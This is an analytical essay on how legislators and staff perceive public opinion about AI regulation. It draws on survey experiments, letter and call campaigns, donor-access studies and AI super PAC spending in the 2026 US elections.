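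It is harder to say whether members of Congress worry about AI more than the public does. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members and governors said they had never or rarely used AI, including the chairs of the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees. People who never use AI are more pessimistic about it than the public as a whole, so if members resemble other non-users and assume the public shares their views, they would overestimate public pessimism. One Republican senator thought inexperience had made several colleagues instinctively hostile to AI.

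Many of the members of Congress who don't use AI are in their seventies or eighties, and older Americans are less pessimistic about AI than younger ones. Other members use it constantly. Senator John Hickenlooper, who is 74, said he used it for everything and added, "I can't believe there's a senator that doesn't use AI." He seems to be projecting his own habits onto other senators, not onto voters.

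### Stereotyping

Projection can't explain why officials sometimes think the public disagrees with them more than it does. The clearest example comes from American foreign policy. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 13,687 members of the public for their views and asked 4,852 foreign policy leaders to estimate what share of Americans held particular views. The leaders included people in government, Congress, universities, think tanks and the media.

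The leaders thought the public was much more isolationist than it was. On average, 80% underestimated support for policies that involve the United States in the world, such as joining international agreements. And 93% overestimated support for policies that would pull it back, such as reducing its commitment to NATO. Across 24 questions, the correlation between the leaders' average estimates and actual public support was only 0.06.

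Leaders who supported an internationalist policy gave higher estimates of public support than opponents did, so projection had some effect. But both groups underestimated it. A shared stereotype of an inward-looking public seems to have outweighed their own opinions.

An experiment in the 2018 surveys tested this explanation more directly. Leaders and members of the public read about an invasion of a weaker African country and said whether the United States should send troops to push the invaders out. A random half read that NATO supported military action, and the other half read that NATO opposed it. NATO's backing raised public support by 19 points, but the leaders' estimates of public support rose by only 4. Leaders whose answers to two other questions suggested a strongly isolationist image of the public made errors 8 to 13 points larger than leaders with a weakly isolationist image.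 Members of the public also estimated each other's views, and their errors were about 15 points smaller than the leaders'. Rescaling affects anyone who is unsure of a percentage, so it is unlikely to explain that difference.

According to a theory from social psychology, people project their own views onto those they see as like themselves and use stereotypes for those they see as different. If this applies to legislators, they would mostly project when thinking about their own party's voters. They would rely more on stereotypes when thinking about the other party's voters, or about how the public sees a subject they consider too technical for it.

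By this theory, an aide who has worked on AI bills for years might see voters as uninformed and judge them by a stereotype. Other policymakers feel they know no more about AI than their constituents do. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, told Otterbein and colleagues that she needed a "primer on AI". A legislator in that position has more reason to treat their own reaction as typical.

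The theory doesn't predict which stereotype officials would hold. An official who thinks voters care only about prices will underestimate their worry about AI, while one who thinks they are frightened of new technology will overestimate it. Officials who believe Republican voters dislike business regulation would underestimate those voters' support for AI rules. No survey seems to have measured how common any of these stereotypes is.

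Polls may not correct officials' stereotypes of the public, because those stereotypes can affect which polls officials believe. An official who is sure that nobody outside Washington thinks about AI may conclude that a poll showing widespread worry must have used a leading question. This suspicion will sometimes be justified, since question format can change results a good deal, as the experiment on data centres showed.

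### The people officials hear from

Officials also learn about voters by meeting them, and some voters are much easier to meet than others. Pereira tested whether this affected what Swedish members of parliament believed about their voters. When white-collar voters disagreed with the majority of a party's voters, the party's members of parliament were 12 points less likely to identify the majority's view correctly. The effect was 11 points for highly educated voters and 4 points for those with high incomes. Disagreement by less privileged groups had no such effect. Members seem to have mistaken the views of professionals for those of their voters in general.

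The effect was stronger among members who had little contact with other groups. Among members who never met blue-collar unions, disagreement by white-collar voters reduced accuracy by 18 points, compared with 12 points among those who met them once or twice a month. When urban voters disagreed with the majority, accuracy fell by 12 points among members who grew up in cities and by 7.5 points among those who grew up in the countryside. The union result is barely statistically significant, and because members choose whom to meet, it doesn't prove that the meetings improved their judgement. The upbringing result shows a similar pattern and can't be explained by members' choices, since they didn't choose where they grew up.

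Pereira also tested whether officials could learn to do better. In November 2018, about two weeks before two national referendums in Switzerland, 2,917 local elected officials predicted how their own municipality would vote. One proposal would have put the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have subsidized farmers whose animals keep their horns. The referendum results then gave figures free of polling error.

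Before making their predictions, one randomly chosen group of officials guessed how common certain kinds of people, such as foreign-born citizens, were in their municipality, and then saw the official figures. These officials were about 6 percentage points more likely than those who received no information to predict the local majority correctly on the treaty proposal. The gain on the horns proposal was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

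Another group saw the same figures and also read a warning that people tend to project their views onto others. These officials projected less than those who saw only the figures, but they were no better at identifying the majority. One possible reason is that about two-thirds of the officials agreed with their local majority, so projecting gave them the right answer. Similarly, if most legislators and most voters want AI regulation, warning legislators against projection could make some of them less accurate.

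Officials who meet mostly professionals would probably underestimate worry about AI, if professionals use AI more than other people do. An official who heard only from heavy users would put the share of people who expect AI to harm the country about 10 points too low, while one who heard only from people who never use AI would put it 15 points too high. Support for regulation would be harder to misread this way, since majorities in both parties and in every age group discussed earlier think government has done too little.

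### Who responds to consultations on AI

Very few people answer when governments formally ask for opinions on AI. *Lost in Translation* examines three consultations, which drew 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. The paper describes this as less than 1% of each population, and the actual shares are far below that, with about one submission per million people in the United States.

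The people who did respond were not typical. In Colombia, where the consultation was open for just over a week, 58% of respondents came from universities. Firms sent almost a quarter of the submissions that Australia published. Australia made the greatest effort to reach people, with a virtual town hall and roundtables that had 549 participants, but it didn't release details of who they were.

In a US consultation on AI models that anyone can download and modify, individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments. About a third of these individuals were anonymous, and the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI. An official who took them for a sample of the public would conclude that people wanted powerful AI to spread more freely, and would probably underestimate how many were worried about it.

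### Letters and calls about AI

Organized letter-writing could cause the opposite error, leading policymakers to overestimate public worry about AI. The non-profit ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and gives its supporters online tools for writing to lawmakers. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used these tools to send more than 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026. Its later count is over 195,000 messages.

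The first pair of figures works out at about five messages per person. An American has only one representative and two senators, so some offices probably heard from the same person more than once. An office that counts messages and not people would then overestimate how many constituents were worried. The size of the error depends on how much more often worried people write:

share of messages from worried people = (k × p) / (k × p + 1 − p)

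Suppose 39% of constituents are worried about AI, and the average worried person sends officials five times as many messages as the average person who isn't worried. Then 76% of the messages will come from worried people. An official who judged opinion by the mail would think that about three-quarters of the district was worried, when most of it was not. If the people who weren't worried wrote five times as often instead, only 11% of the messages would express worry.

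Telephone campaigns have a similar effect. The script in 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* lets callers choose from several requests, such as support for a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. 5 Calls asks people who reach voicemail to leave their street address "to ensure your call is tallied". The address shows that the caller lives in the district, but not that other residents agree. ModernAction's *AI data centers and local power bills* similarly helps people write to Congress about data centres.

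So far, though, organized mail about AI is probably only a small part of what congressional offices receive. The average office gets more than 2,000 messages a week, according to Indigov, a company that sells software for managing them. Even if all 160,000 of ControlAI's messages had gone to Congress and been split evenly among its 535 members, each office would have received about 300 in 14 months, or roughly one in every 400 messages. Those 300 would be much more noticeable if they all arrived in the week before a vote.

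In Britain, ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which persuaded an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The parliamentarians may have signed because the argument convinced them, without changing their minds about how many constituents were worried.

Officials may also discount messages they believe a campaign has organized. Congressional offices often struggle to tell which messages reflect what constituents really feel, according to Ohio State University's summary of the political scientist Michael Neblo's testimony to Congress. Some groups encourage that doubt. Power the Future, an advocacy group, counted 188 local groups opposing data centres in 24 states and asked whether the opposition was "a paid operation by radical green groups", according to Briceno at Fox News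 Digital. An official who believed the opposition was paid could dismiss genuine complaints.

Research cited by Pereira suggests that politicians tend to see opinions they disagree with as less informed. If so, the same letters from voters worried about AI might convince a legislator who already favours regulation that the district is alarmed, while a sceptical colleague discounts them. Contact from voters would then strengthen legislators' assumption that the public shares their views instead of correcting it.

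Many constituents never write to Congress. According to Neblo, four in ten citizens think the people who represent them in Congress are indifferent to what worries them, and a third doubt that lawmakers would ever shift their positions. An office that receives few messages about AI therefore can't assume its constituents are content.

### Getting public opinion from other insiders

Politicians also pick up impressions of the public from one another and from the journalists who cover them. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, built an AI program that went through 114,647 posts on X over about six weeks, mostly from House members and journalists, according to a Washington Sun report described by Mesa. In September the program recommended that Jeffries pursue hearings on AI rather than a bill. Jeffries' office said he had not known about the program and never used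 its material.

A politician who did rely on such a tool would learn what other insiders were saying about AI, which may be quite different from what constituents think. Furnas and LaPira found that projection was common across professions, so a politician who relied on journalists or lobbyists could repeat their errors. Chatbots may be becoming another source. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers*, reports that policymakers in the Penta Group survey drew on AI about as much as on experts and web searches when they formed a view. This probably makes them better informed about voters only if the chatbots' answers draw on good polls.

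### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows when each cause would push officials' estimates down or up. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, most of which is not about AI.

| Cause | Officials underestimate worry if | Officials overestimate worry if | More likely direction for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | they worry less than voters | they worry more than voters | Unclear for worry; slight overestimate of support for regulation |
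| Stereotyping | they think voters care only about prices | they think voters fear new technology | Unclear |
| Contact with professionals and experts | these people use AI more and worry less | these people know more about AI's risks and worry more | Underestimate |
| Organized letters and calls | they dismiss real concern as a campaign | they treat the writers as typical | Overestimate, where campaigns are active |
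| Silence from most constituents | they mistake silence for contentment | – | Underestimate |

Projection and stereotyping predict opposite errors for officials who are worried about AI themselves. They will overestimate how many voters are worried if they project their own views, but underestimate the number if they think voters care only about prices. Researchers could find out which is happening by asking officials for their own view and an estimate of their constituents' views. If officials are projecting, worried officials would guess too high and unworried officials too low. If they share a stereotype, both groups would err in the same direction, as the foreign policy leaders did.

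Suppose 70% of a district is worried, and worried officials guess 50% on average while unworried officials guess 40%. The 10-point gap would suggest that officials project their own views onto voters, but both groups would still be at least 20 points too low. Rescaling, the tendency to shift guesses toward the middle of the scale, could produce some of that shared error, so the survey should also ask about a less common worry, such as losing one's own job to AI. Rescaling would raise guesses about that worry, while believing that voters are indifferent to AI would lower them.

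Officials in the survey could also estimate the views of each party's voters separately. If the theory about similarity is right, officials' own opinions should affect their estimates more for their own party's voters than for the other party's.

Organized mail should raise policymakers' estimates of public worry, while contact with professionals and silence from everyone else should lower them. Comparing offices that receive a lot of mail about AI with those that receive little would not show which effect is stronger, because districts with more worried people probably send more mail. A campaign group could solve this problem by directing its supporters' messages to a randomly chosen half of legislators. Researchers would then ask all the legislators to estimate worry in their districts. Higher estimates in the contacted half would show that the messages had changed what legislators believed.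 Comparing the estimates with polls would show whether the messages had corrected an underestimate or created an overestimate.

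## Do lobbyists and donors distort what policymakers believe about voters?

Officials also hear about voters from lobbyists and donors, who often have a stake in what the officials conclude. The best evidence that this distorts officials' beliefs is a survey of senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors about constituents' opinions, though the survey doesn't prove that the groups caused the errors. None of this research is about AI. AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, according to campaign filings, but the filings don't record what politicians believe about voters.

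### What congressional staff got wrong

In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues emailed the chiefs of staff and legislative directors of every House and Senate office. They received answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices employed 43% of all senior staff but supplied 54% of the respondents. In most other ways the sample resembled senior staff as a whole.

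Each person moved a slider to estimate what percentage of people in the district or state would agree with each of five policy statements. One statement was about repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The researchers compared the answers with estimates of district and state opinion based on surveys that used almost the same wording.

| Policy | True support, lowest to highest area | Staff who guessed too low |
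|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73% to 95% | 91% |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50% to 82% | 78% |
| Repealing the Affordable Care Act | 39% to 69% | 65% |
| Raising the minimum wage | 57% to 90% | Nearly all Republicans, and Democrats on average |
| Infrastructure spending | 72% to 86% | Nearly all Republicans, and Democrats on average |

Staff guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. Within each party, staff from more supportive areas hardly gave higher estimates than staff from less supportive ones. The link between estimated and actual support was statistically significant in only two of ten comparisons, both among Democrats. The survey could easily have missed a modest link, because it included about 50 people per party and true support varied little on some issues. Still, the state politicians in Broockman and Skovron's surveys tracked differences between districts much better.

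Errors in the opinion estimates can't explain all of this. On carbon limits, district estimates are accurate to within about seven points, but 72% of staff were off by more than that. Staff also weren't describing only their member's supporters. All 18 of those interviewed later had taken the question to mean everyone in the district or state, and guesses about carbon limits didn't match the views of voters in the member's own party either.

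Neither a close election nor long experience in Congress made staff reliably more accurate. Republican staff in competitive seats were more accurate about background checks than those in safe seats, but even those who expected their boss to win by only two points were off by about 43 points.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that staff thought constituents were more conservative than they really were on four of the five issues. Rescaling would produce much the same pattern, because most people supported all four policies and uncertain staff would guess closer to 50%. Support for repealing the health law was closer to half, and most staff underestimated that too, which made the public look more liberal than it was. The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that staff overestimate constituents' conservatism. But rescaling can't explain why so many guesses fell far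 below 50%, or why every Democrat underestimated support for repeal while most Republicans overestimated it.

### The link with business and conservative groups

The researchers measured staff's ties to interest groups in three ways. They asked staff how important various organizations were when considering legislation, and compared the ratings of liberal membership groups, such as the Sierra Club, with those of business and conservative groups, such as the US Chamber of Commerce. They also calculated the share of each legislator's campaign money that came from industries affected by the policy, and looked up how many workers in the area belonged to unions.

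All three measures gave similar results. Staff made larger errors if they relied more on business and conservative groups, or if the affected industries provided more of their member's money. Staff made smaller errors where unions were stronger.

But staff may choose contacts who already share their views. Suppose an office survey covers equal numbers of conservative and liberal staff, and the conservatives guess 20 points too low and the liberals 5 points too low, whoever they talk to. If 80% of the conservatives but only 20% of the liberals rely mainly on business groups, staff who rely on those groups will guess 17 points too low on average, and the rest 8 points too low. The survey would show a nine-point gap even though lobbyists had changed nobody's mind.

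This is a serious possibility, because staff members' own opinions were closely related to their errors. The errors of staff who supported a policy differed from those of staff who opposed it by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 points on background checks. The union measure avoids part of the problem, since staff don't choose how many union members live in a district. But heavily unionized districts may elect more Democrats, whose staff made smaller errors on several issues.

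Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues call the correlations "at best suggestive" and say they can't separate the influence of business groups from that of conservative ones. The infrastructure results suggest that business lobbying isn't the whole explanation. The Chamber of Commerce had backed the infrastructure bill that Congress voted on in December 2015, so staff who mistook the Chamber's position for the public's should have overestimated support, but nearly all Republican staff underestimated it.

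### Whose letters count as public opinion

The researchers included two experiments in the survey to get closer to cause and effect. In one, staff imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied whether the letters came from employees of a large local company, ordinary constituents, or members of a non-profit citizens' group. They also varied the number of letters, whether the writers supported the bill, and how similar the wording was.

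When the letters came from company employees, 62% of staff called them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from the citizens' group. More than a third of staff who read about the citizens' group said its letters were "not at all representative".

This experiment is the most direct evidence that business can affect how officials see voters, but it was small, with between 17 and 36 people in each group, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions beforehand. Chance could not easily explain the differences in how representative the letters seemed, but it could easily explain the differences in whether staff would mention the letters to their boss.

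Neither members of a campaign group nor employees of a company with a stake in a bill are typical of a district, and large companies increasingly organize letters from their employees. If staff treat mail about AI the same way, 200 letters from a technology company's employees could convince an office that the district opposes regulation, while 200 from a safety campaign's supporters would change little. The effect could be larger where jobs are scarce, since staff from areas with high unemployment were more likely to consider the employees' letters representative. That result is very uncertain because it comes from subdividing an already small sample.

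The other experiment tested whether groups that give money to a member's campaign change what staff think about policy. Few staff would admit this if asked directly, so the researchers had them count items on a list without having to say which ones they counted. Half of the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a representative of a business or a union, and said how many had given them "a new perspective" on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member".

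The average was 2.84 with the short list and 3.30 with the long one. The difference implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a contributor, but this estimate is very imprecise because the margin of error runs from zero to nearly everyone. The item also doesn't measure what staff believe about voters. Staff would have counted it whether they changed their minds because a contributor made a good argument or because they wanted to keep the contributions coming.

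### Donors get better meetings

Evidence that donors can reach senior officials more easily is firmer. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organization that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, to request meetings with about a dozen of its members in each district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails were identical except that they called these members "local campaign donors" in a randomly chosen third of offices and "local constituents" in the rest.

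| Most senior person the group could meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were about five times as likely as constituents to meet the member or chief of staff. Of the offices contacted, 8 of 64 offered such a meeting to donors and 3 of 127 offered one to constituents. These numbers are small, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The emails didn't say that anyone had given to the member. Kalla and Broockman expect that wealthy donors who give directly to a member would have at least as large an advantage.

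Being a donor made little difference to whether the group got any meeting at all. What changed was how senior the official was.

The experiment did not measure what officials believed about voters before or after the meetings. But CREDO's email said its members wanted to explain why the congressman's "base would like him to cosponsor" the bill, so each meeting would have included a claim about public opinion. Offices may also have thought donors knew more about the bill, cared more about it, or gave a better idea of what party activists wanted. In the last case, the office would be using donors to learn what part of the public wanted.

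Better access did not visibly change policy in this case. Only nine members later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups, which is too few to show whether the meetings had any effect.

Other research suggests that contact affects which voters officials think about. The political scientist Kristina Miler, whose work Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite, found that members of Congress and their staff were more likely to mention businesses and organized groups when recalling who had mattered in past policy debates. Broockman and Skovron attribute part of the error they found to conservatives contacting politicians more often. Neither finding isolates the effect of donors' opinions on officials' estimates.

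Meeting with donors would probably not be enough to hide a large majority from a legislator. Suppose 68% of a district wants more regulation of AI, but only 40% of the donors a legislator meets do. If the legislator estimates public opinion by averaging all conversations, and a quarter of those are with donors, the estimate will be 61%. Donors would have to make up nearly two-thirds of the conversations before the legislator thought the district was evenly split. The distortion would be greater if the legislator gave donors' opinions extra weight, as staff did with letters from company employees.

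### Three routes from money to policy

Money can affect policy without changing anyone's beliefs about voters. Imagine three legislators from districts where 68% of people want more AI regulation. All three meet industry lobbyists and then vote against a popular AI bill.

| Route | What the legislator believes about voters | Reason for voting no | What might change the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about voters | Most oppose new rules | To follow constituents | An accurate poll |
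| Correct belief, outweighed by donors | Most want new rules | To win donors' support, or keep it from an opponent | Less money at stake, or a greater risk of losing votes |
| Persuasion on the merits | Most want new rules | The bill would do more harm than good | Better arguments or a better bill |

Only the first legislator has misjudged constituents, but both vote the same way, so records of donations and votes can't show whether money influenced a vote by distorting the legislator's beliefs about constituents.

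The routes can also combine. A lobbyist might persuade a legislator that AI rules are harmful, and the legislator might then project that view onto constituents. Lobbying would then have created a false belief about voters, even if the lobbyist never mentioned them. This could explain some of the link between congressional staff's business contacts and their errors about constituents.

On the second route, donors may outweigh voters partly because the legislator underestimates the issue's salience.

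### AI money in the 2026 elections

Most of the traceable AI money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The industry's donors backed two rival networks. The larger, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also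 given millions to a related non-profit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by late October, groups favourable to the industry had spent about $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Politicians in both parties therefore had reason to pay attention. The spending figures cover direct spending on candidates and leave out non-profits that don't disclose their donors.

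Companies and executives also gave directly to candidates, including party leaders. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both hold safe seats, so the donors probably wanted goodwill or access, or already agreed with them. The amounts don't show which, and election filings don't record who met lobbyists or what the lobbyists told them about voters.

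The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Sataua gives a slightly higher total for Bores, reporting that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

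Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), but a legislator might still take the result as a sign that voters didn't want AI regulated. Fortune (2026) reported that after winning, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Elsewhere in the primaries, most of the candidates backed by the two networks won. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs, according to CNBC. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won.

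A super PAC's win record can exaggerate how much its money achieved. Fairshake, which is funded by the cryptocurrency industry and is a model for the AI groups, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A legislator who saw only the overall figure would overestimate the group's power to decide elections.

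### How the candidates did in November

The AI networks spent much less on the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, Stan reported.

The table gives results from some of the closer races, using Sataua's figures from the day after the election.

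| Race | Candidate supported | Main AI network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
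| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The South Carolina figure includes spending by a separate super PAC that supports data centres. It was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) noted that Democrats won control of Congress, and a Democrat won every race in the table that had one on the ballot. In Florida, the winner had the support of the network that opposes strict regulation. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so Public First's preference for stronger safeguards doesn't seem to have protected its Republican candidates.

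*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. That count combines the two industries, and crypto groups spent about twice as much as AI groups, so it is weak evidence about AI money in particular.

### Which route did the AI money take?

The spending figures show that legislators had reasons to listen to the AI industry, but they are consistent with all three routes. A super PAC that helps a safe incumbent may be rewarding someone who already agrees with it, which would fit persuasion on the merits. It may also be reminding other incumbents that it could support their opponents. White argues that crypto groups get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them. If AI groups work the same way, legislators could know what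 voters want and still vote with the industry.

There is less evidence for the first route, in which the industry gives legislators a false picture of voters. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, their lobbyists could have unintentionally misled legislators about public opinion. However, Claypool is a critic of the industry, and his remark is about what companies believed, not what they told legislators.

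The election makes the routes harder to separate because it both weakened the threat from AI money and gave legislators new information about voters. A legislator who now becomes more willing to regulate AI may have learned that constituents want it, or may have known that all along and become less afraid of the super PACs. Legislators' estimates of their constituents' opinions from before and after the election could have distinguished these explanations. If a legislator's estimate was already accurate in October, the election could not have changed the legislator's position by correcting it.

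### Can heavy spending inform politicians about voters?

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that spending by industry groups made AI a more visible issue for voters. It may also have made politicians notice the issue, and even alerted them to voter concern they had missed. But the amount a company spends mostly reflects how much regulation could cost it. The $8.1 million spent against Bores shows that Leading the Future's donors cared about AI laws, and they would have had the same reason to spend it if voters had been indifferent.

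How opponents use the spending is more informative. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Candidates normally attack opponents for things they expect voters to dislike, so the nickname is evidence of how Andrews's campaign read the public. Other politicians could reasonably take note of it, but her campaign may have misread voters, and the nickname is about data centres rather than AI in general. Her victory doesn't show that her campaign was right, because Democrats also did well where nobody used that attack.

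The networks' retreat from contested races could also be a signal of how voters feel about AI. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become, and according to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Groups with tens of millions of dollars can afford better polling than most legislators, so their retreat might reflect what that polling found. But they could also have stayed out of close races because primaries in safe seats are a cheaper way to choose members of Congress, or because supporting likely winners is a better way to gain allies there.

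A legislator who followed all of this would have learned that accepting AI money can hurt a campaign, but not whether 40% or 70% of the district is worried about AI. The legislator could therefore turn down the industry's money and still misjudge how many constituents want it regulated.

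## Does telling legislators what constituents think change their beliefs or votes?

An accurate poll could correct legislators who misjudge how many constituents want AI regulated, and an experiment in New Mexico suggests that polls can change votes. Legislators there who received survey results from their own districts became much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But when other researchers offered district opinion data to more than 2,000 American legislators, few looked at it, and those who did were no better informed. No one appears to have tested the effect of giving legislators polls on AI.

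A poll can fail to change a vote at three points. The legislator may never read it, may read it without changing their estimate of what constituents think, or may accept the figures and still vote the same way. The overall effect can therefore be small. If half of legislators read a poll, half of those change their estimate, and half of those change their vote, the poll changes one vote in eight.

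### Do legislators look at the figures?

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 sitting legislators to open a dashboard showing what their constituents thought, based on the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey. They made extensive efforts to reach the legislators, but only 11% opened the dashboard in one experiment and 2.3% in another.

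With so few readers, even an excellent dashboard would barely change what legislators as a group believe. Suppose opening it cut a legislator's average error from 18 points to 9. The average error among everyone invited would then fall by one point if 11% opened it, or by 0.2 points if 2.3% did.

Kalla and Porter titled an op-ed "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want", which prompted the blog discussion *Is it accurate to say, “Politicians Don’t Actually Care What Voters Want”?* (2020). The uptake figures alone can't support a claim that strong, because a legislator who ignores an invitation to a dashboard may be busy or may feel they already know the district.

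In the survey reported in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, 76% of Democratic congressional staff and 86% of Republican staff called constituents' opinions an important consideration when advising their member. In interviews, though, staff said their offices rarely polled constituents on policy. One chief of staff wanted to but said the office lacked the resources. Most offices instead log letters, calls and emails in a database, and commonly check the balance of opinion there before a vote.

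A small amount of mail is enough to get an office's attention. In the experiment with imaginary letters described earlier, staff who imagined twenty letters about a bill were more likely to mention them to their boss than staff who imagined two, by almost a full point on a four-point scale. Twenty letters are very weak evidence of what a district of 700,000 people thinks, but staff already monitor the mail.

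A national poll is less likely to interest these offices. Only 20% of Democratic staff and 33% of Republican staff considered national opinion important. Most polling on AI is national, so an office could dismiss it as unrepresentative of its own constituents, even though opinion on AI regulation probably varies little between districts.

Legislators open some messages about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators one of six messages, chosen at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control message gave only background on the think tank.

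Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting the legislators who clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control message, which would be a rise from, say, 10% of legislators to 13%. Expert information had about the same effect. Messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as messages about the economy and competition with China, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

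This experiment sent legislators information about AI, but none of the messages Schiff and Schiff describe told them what their constituents thought. A click also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The experiment suggests that a poll might attract more readers if it came with a constituent's story, but nobody has tested that combination.

Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, so interest in such messages may have fallen as more states have legislated. Legislators also engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so those with the least help finding out what voters think may be the hardest to reach by email.

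### Do they believe what they read?

Legislators who opened Kalla and Porter's dashboard were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions than those who didn't. Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. The legislators may also have glanced at the figures and forgotten them. Only about 260 of the 2,346 legislators (11%) opened the dashboard, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

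Politicians can also reject an opinion by deciding that the people who hold it don't understand the issue. Butler and Dynes (2015), in *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree*, showed state legislators and elected municipal officials a letter, supposedly from a constituent. The letter supported the official's position on an issue in half the cases and opposed it in the other half. Officials who read an opposing letter were less likely to think the writer understood the issue or held the view strongly. They were also more likely to suspect that an interest group had supplied the text.

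Butler and Dynes found the same pattern on issues that don't divide the parties. AI regulation divides the parties less than most subjects, but this evidence suggests that legislators who oppose it may still discount the views of constituents who want it.

A legislator can accept that 68% of constituents want more regulation and still vote against it because they think most of those constituents haven't thought the issue through. A poll of several hundred people is harder to dismiss this way than one letter, but it can still be dismissed. Researchers who asked only for the percentage would count this legislator as well informed without learning why the legislator ignored it.

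Officials' beliefs do improve in some experiments, as in Pereira's Swiss study, where population figures slightly improved officials' predictions of a local vote.

### Do they change their own views?

Belgian members of parliament who felt unsure of re-election adapted their positions to their voters' views when researchers told them what those voters wanted. In the experiment, reported in *Electoral incentives make politicians respond to voter preferences*, a randomly chosen half of the members saw real survey data showing that their party's voters supported a policy proposal. All the members then said what position they would take on it.

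Some of this change may be sincere. *How public opinion information changes politicians' opinions and behavior* reports that Belgian members updated their own opinions, much as ordinary citizens do when they learn where their preferred party stands. A politician who has adopted the voters' view may be more likely to keep it after the election than one who is only trying to protect a seat. In both articles, though, members were describing their views and intentions to researchers, which is much easier than voting against their party.

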